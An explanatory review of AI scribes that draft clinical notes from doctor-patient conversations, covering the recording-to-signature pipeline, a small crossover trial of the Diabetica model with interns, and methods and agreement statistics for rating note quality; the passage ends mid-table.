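# AI-drafted clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations: completeness, conciseness, time, satisfaction and errors

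## How an AI draft is made from a consultation

A clinical note is the written record of one meeting between a clinician and a patient. Clinicians used to write, type or dictate the whole note themselves. In many clinics, a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now writes a first version from the conversation, and the clinician corrects and signs it. The AI draft is the model's text before any clinician has edited it. The signed note is the text that a clinician has reviewed, edited and accepted into the patient's record.

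An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from the consultation. Many papers call it an ambient scribe because the microphone runs in the background while doctor and patient talk. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, which reports on a rollout at the Cleveland Clinic in the United States, describes tools that record the conversation with consent and turn it into a formatted draft "for the clinician to review, edit, and sign".

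Estimates of how many doctors use AI scribes vary widely. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February 2026, 28% of 1,342 US physicians said they had brought AI into their practice to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% covers awareness or use of any AI. Doximity, a company that sells AI scribes, asked about them more directly and found that 29% of the US physicians it surveyed used them in January 2026, up from 20% in April 2025. In the UK, *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 general practitioners (GPs) were current users in September and October 2025, but *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs from August 2025, put the share at 14%. A month of growth can't explain that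 gap, but the two surveys recruited from different online panels, neither of which was a random sample of GPs.

Hospitals have adopted these tools faster than those figures for individual doctors might suggest. According to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic, the country's largest electronic record system, had adopted one by June 2025. That count includes hospitals whose parent organization was still installing a tool.

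### The note and its readers

Most people who read a note were not at the consultation. The same doctor reads it at the next visit, but so does a colleague who has never met the patient, and a pharmacist or nurse acts on the plan. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) traces the output of AI scribes into prescriptions, billing, insurance and later clinical decisions. A court may also read the note. Doctors in England told Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, that they write in enough detail to protect themselves if someone brings a case. Derksen and colleagues point out that taking notes also supports the doctor's reasoning.

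Many notes follow the SOAP layout (Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan), which the American physician Lawrence Weed developed as part of a scheme for organizing records around the patient's problems. The Subjective section holds what the patient reports, and the Objective section holds findings, such as the physical examination, measurements and laboratory results. The Assessment section gives the clinician's interpretation, usually a diagnosis or a short list of possible diagnoses. The Plan section lists the next steps, including drugs and doses, tests, advice and follow-up.

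### An invented consultation

The consultation below is invented. The patient is 61, has type 2 diabetes and takes metformin, the usual first tablet for the condition. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly the past three months.

1. The doctor asks about the weekend, and the patient says it rained through the whole of a grandson's football match.
2. Asked about sugars, the patient says, "The meter at home said 11.2 before breakfast yesterday." (The unit is mmol/L; in US units this is about 202 mg/dL.)
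3. The patient takes metformin, "500, twice a day", and misses the odd evening tablet.
4. The doctor asks, "Any numbness or tingling in your feet?" The patient answers, "No, none of that."
5. The patient mentions getting up twice a night to pass urine, for about three weeks now.
6. The doctor looks at both feet, feels the pulses, and says only, "Lovely, socks back on."
7. "Let's put the metformin up to 1,000 twice a day," says the doctor.
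8. The patient says that the last quick increase brought on an awful stomach.
9. "Then stay on 500 in the morning, and take 1,000 with your evening meal."
10. The doctor sees no allergies on the screen and asks if that is right. "Penicillin," says the patient. "I came out in hives."
11. The doctor says that an HbA1c is overdue and that the patient should book it at reception on the way out.
12. They agree to meet again when the result is in, and the patient asks about the doctor's holiday.

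A good signed note of this visit could be very short.

| Part | Signed note |
|---|---|
| Subjective | Home glucose 11.2 mmol/L before breakfast yesterday. Metformin 500 mg twice daily, misses some evening doses. Passing urine twice a night for 3 weeks. No numbness or tingling in feet. Allergy: penicillin (hives). |
| Objective | Feet: skin intact, pulses present. |
| Assessment | Type 2 diabetes, glucose too high. |
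| Plan | Metformin 500 mg morning, 1,000 mg with evening meal (stomach upset after earlier quick increase). Patient to book HbA1c. Review with result. |

### From the microphone to the signature

An AI draft starts with a recording of the consultation. In the English clinics that Cresswell and colleagues observed, the clinician greeted the patient, asked for consent, switched the recording on and mostly stopped typing. The recording misses anything that happens in silence. In line 6 the doctor examines the feet without saying what they are like, so software that works only from the sound cannot write the Objective part of that note. Clinicians in the English study added medication doses, relevant history, and items nobody had said aloud, such as prescription numbers and reimbursement codes. Some began to speak their findings and reasoning aloud for the recording, one GP "as if there was a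 ghost in the room". A microphone can also pick up too much. Jaiswal and colleagues describe Indian outpatient clinics where relatives answer for the patient, staff interrupt, and a consultation lasts around two minutes.

Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. Engineers usually grade it by word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. This measure gives a missing "um" the same weight as a missing "no". Because WER doesn't measure clinical impact, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, had clinicians compare what people said with what the software wrote and label the clinical impact of each discrepancy.

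A little background noise can cause serious errors, as Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond WER*. They mixed noise into recordings of 272 acted consultations and changed nothing else in the process. Some of the resulting errors were small changes in wording. The "don't" was dropped from one patient's statement, "I don't see that larger circular rash". Pain for two hours became pain for two days, and three or four flights of stairs became three or four steps. For one patient with a sore ankle, the errors added a question about blood in the stool and a prescription for metformin. Mild, steady noise, such as that of an office or cafeteria, raised the word error rate only from 16.5% to 17.3%, but the share of outputs rated unsafe doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%. A second language model rated the outputs against a reference that physicians had checked, so the increase is more trustworthy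 than the exact percentages.

The transcript also needs to show who is speaking. Separating the speakers is called diarization. *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025) reports tests of two widely used open-source diarization programs on real conversations between clinicians and patients. The better one had an error rate of 21%, made up of speech it missed (9.0%), speech it credited to the wrong person (7.9%) and other sound it mistook for speech (4.2%). Commercial scribes may well do better. If software credits the doctor's question in line 4 to the patient, a symptom the patient denied turns into a complaint. Jaiswal and colleagues also warn of the reverse, where software credits a patient's symptom to the clinician and it enters the note as a finding.

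Next, the transcript goes to the language model with an instruction (the prompt) and usually a template that fixes the headings. For the diabetes visit, the prompt might ask for a SOAP note in short phrases, with every drug and dose, no small talk, and nothing that wasn't said. If the template has no heading for tests still to be booked, the HbA1c may be left out. If it has a heading for foot examination, the model may fill it in even if the recording contains no finding. A supplier told Cresswell and colleagues that clinicians kept wanting to adjust their own prompts and that the health care provider did not allow changes it had not approved. So two clinics with the same product can get different drafts from the same conversation, and the results of any study of an AI scribe depend partly on the template.

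The model then writes the draft piece by piece, at each point choosing a likely continuation of the prompt, the transcript and its own text so far. It has to condense the conversation by leaving things out, and work out which statements still hold. Lines 7 and 9 both give a metformin dose with equal confidence, and only the order of the lines and the word "then" show which one the patient should take. The basic procedure does not compare the finished sentences with the transcript, so the draft can include a fluent sentence that nothing in the transcript supports.

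Developers can add a step that compares the draft with the transcript. Jiang and colleagues made their model attach a word-for-word quotation to each safety-relevant entry and deleted entries whose quotation did not appear in the transcript. They acknowledge that this leaves more gaps in the record. It also doesn't catch errors in the transcript, because the quotation will match the mistake.

Finally, the clinician reads the draft, corrects it, adds what the microphone could not catch, and signs it. If the scribe is separate from the record system, the clinician also copies the text across by hand and may leave some out. Clinicians have a duty to review the draft, and in principle their review can correct every earlier error. But errors are easy to miss, because a wrong dose can look as plausible as a right one and nothing in the text marks an omission.

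### Recordings, transcripts and charts

Some studies of AI-written notes start from audio and others from text, but people often quote the results together as if they all started from audio. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, distinguish between systems that work from speech and systems that turn one text into another. The second group needs to be split again, because a transcript of today's visit is very different from the patient's existing chart.

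A study that starts from a live recording tests every step of the process, while one that gives the model a clean written transcript tests only the writing. The second kind can show that the model confused the two metformin doses, but not that cafeteria noise obscured a "no". The conversations used in studies are also often not real consultations. Jaiswal and colleagues list thirteen collections of conversations between patients and clinicians and class only one as coming from real clinical encounters. It contains 162 conversations from a teaching hospital and is not public. Most of the others are simulated, and four come from web forums, where patients and doctors type to each other with long gaps between messages.

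Some studies use in-between designs. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), staff of the scribe company Suki, gave physicians the recordings and transcripts of 97 outpatient visits and compared the physicians' notes with the AI's notes of the same visits. This is a fair test of writing a note from a recording, but weaker evidence of how the AI's notes compare with those the treating doctor would have written after seeing the patient in person.

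Drafting a note from the chart is a different task. Griot and colleagues built an assistant for a Brussels hospital that gives the model the patient's recorded allergies, conditions and medications, plus up to 20 earlier documents from the hospital's records, within a limit of 50,000 characters. Doctors used it mostly to summarize, look things up and draft notes. The typical danger with this method is old information. The invented patient's chart lists no allergies and metformin 500 mg twice a day, and a draft from that chart alone would repeat both even if they were out of date.

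### Terms for the quality of a draft

The studies use a handful of terms for what is good or bad about a note, not always in the same sense. In what follows they have these meanings:

- *Completeness* is the degree to which a note keeps the clinically important information of the consultation. A draft that keeps the home glucose value, the allergy, the final dose and the HbA1c scores well on it.
- *Conciseness* is the degree to which a note leaves out unimportant information. A draft that mentions the football match is less concise than one that doesn't.
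- *Correctness* is the degree to which a note is free of false information. "Metformin 1,000 mg twice daily" under Plan makes the draft less correct.
- An *omission* is an important fact that came up in the consultation and is missing from the note, such as the penicillin allergy.
- A *fabrication* is a statement that nothing in the consultation supports, such as "patient follows a low-carbohydrate diet". Many papers call this a hallucination.

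A draft can have one of these qualities without the others. Reviewers in the study by Palm and colleagues scored the AI's notes as more thorough than the physicians' but less succinct. A draft can also be free of fabrications and still be dangerous. The doctor did say "1,000 twice a day", so a reader who searches the transcript for the wrong dose will find it. Completeness and conciseness both depend on what counts as important. Everyone would keep the allergy and drop the rain, but two experienced doctors could reasonably disagree about whether a note that omits the odd missed evening tablet is incomplete or just short.

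## A crossover trial with eight interns

In an early test of AI drafts, Wei, Ying and colleagues (2025, *Diabetica*) had eight interns write notes for the same five diabetes cases twice, once with a language model's help and once without. They timed the work, had experts score the notes and asked the interns what they thought of the help. The study is tiny, but it measures both time and quality in the same people on the same cases. Measuring both matters because a doctor can save time by checking less.

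The team works mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Fudan University's Zhongshan Hospital. Wei and colleagues posted the paper in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025 for a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. No journal version seems to have followed.

### The model

Diabetica is a small language model for questions about diabetes. The team made it by fine-tuning Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, which means they trained it further on a narrower set of text. That set contained 9,230 question-and-answer dialogues, 803 multiple-choice questions and 110 fill-in-the-blank questions. GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the dialogues from guidelines, textbooks, drug labels and exam questions.

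Fine-tuning on unfamiliar text can damage a model's general abilities. To limit this, the team had Qwen2 answer each question and merge its answer with the original, then trained on the merged version. The resulting model got 87.2% of 312 exam questions right, compared with 77.6% for Qwen2 and 79.2% for GPT-4.

That is a good score for a small model, but it is little evidence of how well the model writes notes. The training material consists of questions and answers, not consultations paired with finished records, so Diabetica's ability to write a record probably came mostly from Qwen2. The result is also outdated as a measure of what models can do. *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, from the next generation of the same family, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than either.

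The trial's design remains more relevant, because newer models still need this kind of test. In ADA Meeting News' *Presenter profile* (2026), David Liebovitz of Northwestern University lists AI scribes among the uses of language models that work in diabetes care today, but thinks the field still lacks rigorous evaluations of its own.

### The procedure

The five cases were real and covered different aspects of diabetes. Each was a multi-turn dialogue between a patient and a doctor. The interns had not taken part in these conversations and worked from text, so the study tests only note-writing. Wei and colleagues don't say whether the dialogues were transcripts of speech or typed messages.

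The study ran as follows:

1. The team split the interns at random into two groups of four.
2. One group wrote up the five cases without Diabetica, and the other group wrote them up with it.
3. Everyone waited a week.
4. The groups swapped conditions and wrote up the same five cases again.
5. Three experts scored the notes from 1 to 5 for completeness, conciseness and correctness.
6. Within a week of the end, the interns filled in a satisfaction questionnaire.

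If every intern finished every case, the trial produced 40 notes per condition. A crossover study compares each participant with themselves. A slow typist is slow with and without the model, so differences between interns affect the result less than if four had worked only with Diabetica and four only without it.

### Time and quality

| Average | With Diabetica | Without Diabetica | Difference |
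|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 750 seconds | 976 seconds | 226 seconds less (p < 0.05) |
| Completeness | 4.88 | 4.38 | 0.50 higher (p < 0.001) |
| Conciseness | 4.70 | 4.75 | Not significant |
| Correctness | 4.83 | 4.80 | Not significant |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if assistance had no effect. The interns saved 3 minutes and 46 seconds per case, or about 23%. Over five cases, that comes to about 19 minutes per intern.

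The average note fell 0.62 points short of a perfect completeness score without help and 0.12 short with it, which is a large gain given how little room there was for improvement. A draft could help by listing facts that an intern might overlook in a long dialogue, such as the penicillin allergy mentioned in one line of the invented diabetes visit. But Wei and colleagues don't report which facts the interns left out when they worked alone, so the gain could consist of allergies and doses or of much less important details.

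### What the clock covered

Wei and colleagues describe the time in the methods as each intern's overall time "for reading these cases", but in the results as the time the interns used for the records. Weiran Huang, one of the two corresponding authors, describes it in Chinese-language slides on *Diabetica* as the time to complete the record.

The slides are probably right, because sixteen minutes is a very long time for reading one written conversation but believable for reading it and then writing it up. Nobody outside the team can tell whether the measurement also includes the time the model took to produce its text or the time the interns spent checking the draft against the dialogue.

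Some interns may have skimmed the dialogue or skipped parts of it when they had a draft. If so, some of the 226 seconds saved came from less reading rather than faster writing. That part of the saving would disappear in a clinic, where the doctor has just spoken to the patient and has no dialogue to read. The doctor would also remember the conversation and might spot a mistake in the draft sooner than an intern who had never met the patient.

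### The same five cases a week later

A week is long enough to forget the wording of a dialogue but probably not a patient with an unusual drug reaction, so the interns likely had an advantage in the second round. The crossover design deals with part of this problem, because half the interns used Diabetica in that round and half did not. If memory helps equally in both conditions, its effect cancels out when the averages are compared.

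It may not help equally. Suppose that the true saving from Diabetica is *d* seconds per case. Memory saves *a* seconds when the second round is the assisted one, and *b* seconds when the second round is the unassisted one. With two groups of equal size, the study then measures

measured saving = *d* + (*a* − *b*) / 2

An intern who has already written the note by hand can probably check a draft of it very quickly. If that saves 200 seconds, while memory saves only 100 seconds for someone who has to write the whole note out again, the study overstates the benefit by 50 seconds per case. (These numbers are invented.)

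The completeness results could be biased in the opposite direction. An intern who saw a thorough draft in the first round may remember to include the same facts a week later without one. This would make the unassisted notes more complete and the measured benefit of Diabetica smaller than the real one.

The first round alone would be free of these effects, since nobody had seen the cases before. Comparing only four interns with four would still be a useful check, but Wei and colleagues don't give results by round. A better design would use ten cases. Each intern could write five with the model and five without it, and the team could rotate the cases so that each appeared equally often in both conditions. No intern would see the same case twice, and the amount of writing would stay the same.

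### Scores near the top of the scale

Five of the six average ratings are 4.70 or higher out of 5, so the experts had little room to give a better note a higher rating. The lack of a significant difference in conciseness or correctness is therefore weak evidence that assistance affected neither.

Each note may have received a single score, perhaps because the three experts divided the notes among themselves or agreed on a joint score. All six averages are values that 40 whole-number scores per condition would produce. For completeness, they correspond to totals of 195 points out of 200 with Diabetica and 175 without. If each expert had rated all 40 notes, there would have been 120 ratings per condition. Averages of 120 ratings could also land on these six values, but it would be quite a coincidence.

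If so, the correctness scores totaled 193 points with Diabetica and 192 without, a difference of one point across 40 notes. At least 32 of the 40 unassisted notes must have had full marks. An average score is a poor way to detect rare but dangerous errors. If one note contained a wrong insulin dose and its score fell from 5 to 1, the average would drop by only 0.1. Even if the experts had found no dangerous errors in the 40 assisted notes, an exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate would still reach about 9%. A count of errors by severity would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't include one.

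High scores are common with these ratings. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study of 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital, clinicians rated the same three qualities on the same five-point scale, and all the median scores were between 4.5 and 5.

Another difficulty is that the definitions don't fully match the rating scale. Wei and colleagues had the experts rate notes from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which suits a statement about one note, such as that it contains no errors. But their table of definitions is partly worded for comparisons. The definition of correctness, for example, refers to whether the summary includes "less false information", and it is not clear what the summary should be compared with. An expert who compared two notes side by side could reasonably have given different scores from one who judged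 each note alone.

### Who scored the notes, and what they knew

Wei and colleagues don't report whether the experts who scored the notes were blinded, that is, unaware of who or what wrote each one. In another test in the same paper, experts compared Diabetica's answers to 20 online patient questions with doctors' answers. For that test, the team removed the names, shuffled the answers and labelled them "Response 1" and "Response 2". They may well have taken similar precautions with the interns' notes without reporting them. If they didn't, an expert who hoped the model would work could have scored the assisted notes a little more generously, especially for completeness, which depends on a judgment about what is important.

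The paper also doesn't report inter-rater agreement on the notes, meaning how closely the experts' scores for the same note matched. This matters because the experts sometimes disagreed in the online-question test, even though all three had the same written definitions. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.14 for readability to 0.65 for correctness, with completeness at 0.52. Two of the three experts found Diabetica's answers clearly more readable than the doctors', while the third slightly preferred the doctors' for readability.

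### Forty notes from eight people

Forty notes per condition sounds like a reasonable sample, but the notes are not 40 independent pieces of evidence. Five come from each intern, and an intern who tends to leave out family history will probably do so in all five. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of notes per intern and ρ measures how alike one intern's results are. At 0 they are no more alike than results from different interns, and at 1 they are identical. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and 40 notes would carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The real value of ρ is unknown.

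The analysis of completeness seems not to have allowed for this. Wei and colleagues don't name the statistical test for the record-writing study, but elsewhere in the paper they use the paired Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between paired scores. With one average difference for each of the eight interns, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. The reported value is below 0.001, so if they used this test, they must have treated individual notes or ratings as independent.

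The shortage of cases is even more severe, because there are only five, and each counts as one observation when we ask whether Diabetica would help with other diabetes cases. Even if assistance had improved completeness in all five, the same test could not have given a p-value below 2/2⁵, or about 0.06. Wei and colleagues call their design "multi-reader multi-case", a term from medical imaging research, where the usual analysis allows for variation among both readers and cases, but they don't report such an analysis.

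For time, the team recorded an overall figure for each intern, so the comparison probably rests on eight pairs. The paper gives no interval around the 226-second saving, but the p-value allows a rough estimate of one. The single star in the team's chart usually means a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. If it does here, and the team used an ordinary paired t-test, the 95% interval would run from 73 to 379 seconds at its narrowest and from almost 0 to about 450 at its widest. The true saving could be a trivial share of the time or over a third of it.

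The gain in completeness is still large enough that luck alone is unlikely to explain it. A more worrying explanation would be that the experts knew which notes were written with AI help.

### Comparisons the trial left out

The experts scored the interns' finished notes, not the AI drafts, so the 4.83 for correctness doesn't show how many errors Diabetica made. The drafts may have been nearly flawless, or the interns may have corrected a wrong dose in half of them. A busy doctor who signs after a quick look could miss such errors. A later trial in Kyoto, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, kept the unedited drafts as a separate group so that they could be assessed on their own.

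The Kyoto team also gave the doctors who worked without AI a template that matched the one behind the drafts. Wei and colleagues mention no template for their unassisted interns. The better completeness scores may therefore come from the drafts' headings, since a heading such as "Allergies" reminds an inexperienced writer to look for them. A blank template might have produced some of the same gain without a language model.

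### What the interns thought

The questionnaire had four items. On three of them, the interns rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| The summary is complete and accurate | 3.75 |
| The summary could save time when writing records | 4.13 |
| The intern would like to use the system in future practice | 4.00 |

The interns were least positive about the draft itself. Their score of 3.75 is well below the experts' scores for the finished notes. Different people were answering different questions, but we would expect such a gap if the interns had found things to fix. The statement they rated also combines two qualities, so an intern who found the drafts complete but sometimes wrong could not say so.

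Five of the eight interns preferred working with Diabetica, two preferred working without it, and one had no preference. Wei and colleagues conclude that most physicians accepted the tool well. That is true of these eight, but an exact 95% interval around five out of eight runs from roughly 24% to 91%, so the result is compatible with a tool that most interns would rather not use. If the seven interns with a preference had chosen by coin toss, a split at least as uneven as five to two would have come up about 45% of the time. The interns also gave their opinions to the team that had built the model, which may have made some of them kinder. Since the paper gives no times for individual interns, readers can't check whether the two who preferred working without Diabetica were the ones for whom the draft saved no time.

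## How expert raters score a note

The notes that the interns wrote with Diabetica's help averaged 4.88 out of 5 for completeness. How much that score means depends on what the experts compared the notes with, how the scale was worded, who the experts were, and whether other experts would have given similar scores. Studies of AI scribes differ on all of these points. In *Validating Digital Scribes*, Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies from 2020 to early 2025 and found that none followed an established, published validation framework, though a few borrowed existing questionnaires.

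### What the rater compares the note with

A rater who sees only the note can judge how well it reads but cannot check its accuracy. When staff at a Melbourne emergency department scored notes this way in 2017, one rater gave every note 4 out of 5 for accuracy because they could not assess it without having been at the consultation.

A rater who checks an AI draft against the same software transcript that the model worked from can't see the transcription errors. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), physicians instead listened to the full recordings of 55 consultations in Riyadh, most of them in Arabic, and scored the English notes against what they heard.

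Another option is to compare the draft with a clinician's note of the same visit, as ten of the 16 studies in Kerimoğlu and colleagues' review did. Someone with training has then already decided what matters, and software can do the scoring. Seven of the studies used ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share. For the invented diabetes visit, the wrong plan "metformin 1,000 mg twice daily" could score well on ROUGE because it shares most of its words with the right one.

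Clinicians' notes have gaps and mistakes too, which is a problem when researchers use them as answer keys. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited the clinician-written notes in two public collections used this way. PriMock57 contains British primary care consultations with actors as patients, and ACI-Bench contains simulated American outpatient visits. All 53 PriMock57 notes and all 45 ACI-Bench notes in the audit differed materially from their transcripts, meaning in ways that could change how someone understands or manages the patient. PriMock57 notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each, and ACI-Bench notes averaged 7.1. Missing facts were the largest group, followed in PriMock57 by outright errors. Other discrepancies were guesses recorded as certainties. For example, one doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the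 note recorded a definite diagnosis.

A single AI model did this audit to a strict standard, and PriMock57's notes are terse by design. Doctors probably left out some of the "missing" facts on purpose, so the figure of 100% isn't very informative. But even if half the discrepancies were harmless, an AI draft scored against one of these notes could lose marks several times for correct content.

It is also unclear how many facts a complete note should contain. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 consultations and listed the facts a note on each had to include, about 24 per consultation. An AI model given only the transcripts listed about 42 per consultation, including nearly all of the researchers' facts. A note with just the researchers' 24 facts would be complete by their list but about 57% complete by the model's.

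When raters compare an AI-drafted note with a clinician's, the result depends partly on which clinician wrote it. In the study by Palm and colleagues, one physician per specialty wrote all the reference notes. Both raters in obstetrics and gynecology preferred the physician's notes, while both in general medicine preferred the AI's. This may reflect differences between the two physicians more than between the two specialties.

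The third standard is the patient's chart. Raters need it to see that a note has missed last week's blood test or repeated an old drug list. But the chart in the invented visit lists no allergies, so a rater who trusted it would mark a correct entry about a penicillin allergy as an error.

### What the scales ask

The simplest approach is to give each quality one rating. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI scribes on four simulated consultations, using a three-point scale from poor to excellent. An accurate note was "true and free from errors or hallucinations", a comprehensive one had all relevant information "without omissions", and a concise one avoided "unnecessary elaboration or redundancy". The study averaged these three ratings with four others, including one for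 organization. By this measure, all six products produced good to excellent notes, but none was consistently free of errors. A note with a wrong dose can still average well because good organization can raise its score.

PDQI-9, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, has the same weakness. Stetson, Bakken and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*, tested it on admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries, years before language models wrote any. Raters score nine items from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), for a total between 9 and 45. These four matter most here:

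- *Accurate*: "It is free of incorrect information."
- *Thorough*: the note "documents all of the issues of importance to the patient".
- *Succinct*: the note is short and focused, and doesn't repeat itself.
- *Synthesized*: the note "reflects the author's understanding of the patient's status".

The remaining items are up-to-date, useful, organized, comprehensible and internally consistent. Accuracy therefore accounts for only a ninth of the total score, and no item covers harm. The "synthesized" item is hard to apply when a language model wrote the note.

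Researchers have responded by changing the instrument. Palm and colleagues dropped "up-to-date", added fairness and suitability for the specialty, and had raters mark hallucinations as present or absent. Khan and colleagues replaced two items with freedom from hallucination and accurate translation into English. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (2026) used ten items, including freedom from hallucination and from bias, scored out of a total of 50. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* (2026) used eight items and reworded "synthesized" so that clinicians judged whether the note reflected "my understanding of the patient's status". *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), which studied US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, left out "useful" because it was too ambiguous to apply, and added 18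 elements such as a medication list.

These changes are all reasonable, but they make the totals impossible to compare, even after conversion to percentages. The new items also change how much each type of error affects the total. If a scale has separate items for accuracy and hallucination, a note can lose points on both for an invented statement but only on thoroughness for a missing allergy.

QNOTE is an older instrument for scoring outpatient notes. Raters give each component of its 12 elements 100, 50 or 0 points, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (2026). One element is adverse drug reactions, so raters have to check for allergies. But if the final score is the average of the 12 elements, a missing allergy section lowers a score of 100 by only about 8 points.

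### The g-AMIE rubric

Google researchers adapted QNOTE for g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text chat and writes a SOAP note. The system must not give patients individual medical advice. A physician reviews and edits the note, then decides what to tell the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which actors played each of 60 patients once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same ban on advice and wrote their own notes. Independent physicians then rated every section of each note for completeness, accuracy and readability.

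The answer options are the best feature of this rubric because they refer to clinical consequences. The second-best answer for completeness allows "some omissions that are not clinically significant", while lower answers involve clinically significant omissions. The accuracy options likewise distinguish harmful claims from harmless ones.

The readability question is less well designed. It combines style, organization, priorities and conciseness in one answer, so a rater who finds a note clear but far too long can't record both opinions. For example, the physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's notes often shortened them, and in later interviews described the Subjective section as a long, wordy paragraph, but the notes still received higher readability ratings than the clinicians' notes.

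Raters also scored g-AMIE's unedited notes higher for completeness and accuracy, except in the Objective section, which it often left empty. They judged 80% of its records sufficient for later care, compared with 53% and 75% for the two groups of clinicians. Editing didn't reliably help, and in 21.7% of scenarios the physician's edits made g-AMIE's list of possible diagnoses worse. The clinicians worked under an unfamiliar restriction, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the test probably underestimates them.

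The rubric measures how well a note records the conversation, "irrespective of omissions in the dialogue", so a perfect record of a poor interview would get full marks. Vedadi and colleagues therefore scored diagnoses and plans separately against an answer key. For example, one of g-AMIE's notes did not mention that the patient might need hospital care, and raters could identify this fault only through the separate scoring.

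### Counting errors by harm

Experts can list every error in a note and grade the harm each could do, rather than giving overall ratings. Fox and colleagues call an error critical if the next clinician would "plausibly DO something different if this error stood", or if it removes a safeguard. An error is supporting if it only makes the note a weaker record, and peripheral if it has no plausible clinical consequence. Grading errors individually means that a wrong dose can't be hidden by an average score. But an error count is of little use for judging whether anyone would want to read the note, and it depends heavily on how strictly the raters define an error.

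### Raters and blinding

Studies use anywhere from one rater to dozens. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024), one member of the study team gave all the PDQI scores. In Ha and colleagues' study, four team members rated separately and then settled their differences in weekly discussions. Discussion can catch oversights, but the final scores don't show how much the raters disagreed at first. The trial with medical students' notes used eight raters who were more senior students. They may apply a course's rules carefully but have less experience of what goes wrong when a fact is missing.

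A rater's specialty also matters, because a cardiologist will notice a missing detail about chest pain that a general physician might overlook. Khan and colleagues chose raters from different specialties than the recorded doctors so that they would be less likely to recognize a colleague's voice. This protected the doctors' identities, but the raters had somewhat less expertise in the specialties they were judging. The choice of raters did not hide the role of AI, since the AI scribe had written every note in the study.

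When a study compares AI with people, removing names is not enough to hide who or what wrote each note from the raters. *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes*, a 2018 trial of dictation, also removed any formatting that might reveal how a doctor had produced a note. Style is much harder to remove. AI notes are often longer and more uniform, so anyone who has used an AI scribe for a month could probably recognize them.

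Palm and colleagues labelled the two notes of each visit "Model 1" and "Model 2", which hid that a physician had written one of them. In their results, Model 1 is always the AI. If the raters saw the same labels throughout, they could have formed an opinion of "Model 1" after a few visits and applied it to the rest. Assigning the labels randomly for each visit would prevent this. Researchers could also ask raters at the end to guess which notes a machine wrote, and report how often they were right.

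### When two raters agree

Suppose two raters score 20 notes for accuracy. Each gives 19 notes a 5 and one note a 4, but they give the 4 to different notes. They agree on 18 of the 20 notes, or 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Two raters who each give a 5 at random in 95% of cases will agree 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time. With an observed agreement of 0.900, kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance.

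The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between notes rather than from differences between raters or noise. When nearly every note gets a 5, the scores hardly vary, so the ICC falls to about zero even though the raters agree. An ICC can describe the reliability of one rater's scores or of a group's average. Averages are much more reliable, so a high ICC for the average of a panel of 20 doesn't mean that any one member is reliable.

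Gwet's AC2 is designed to avoid very low values when nearly all scores are the same. It gives partial credit for near misses and estimates chance agreement differently. In AC1, the version without partial credit, π is the share of ratings that received a given score, and chance agreement is the sum of π(1 − π) over all possible scores, divided by one less than the number of possible scores. For the 20 notes on a five-point scale, this gives 0.095 / 4, or about 2%, instead of 90.5%.

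Palm and colleagues used yet another statistic, rWG. It compares the variance of the raters' scores for a note with the variance we would expect if they chose at random from the whole scale, which is 2 on a five-point scale. The same 20 pairs of scores give these results:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 |
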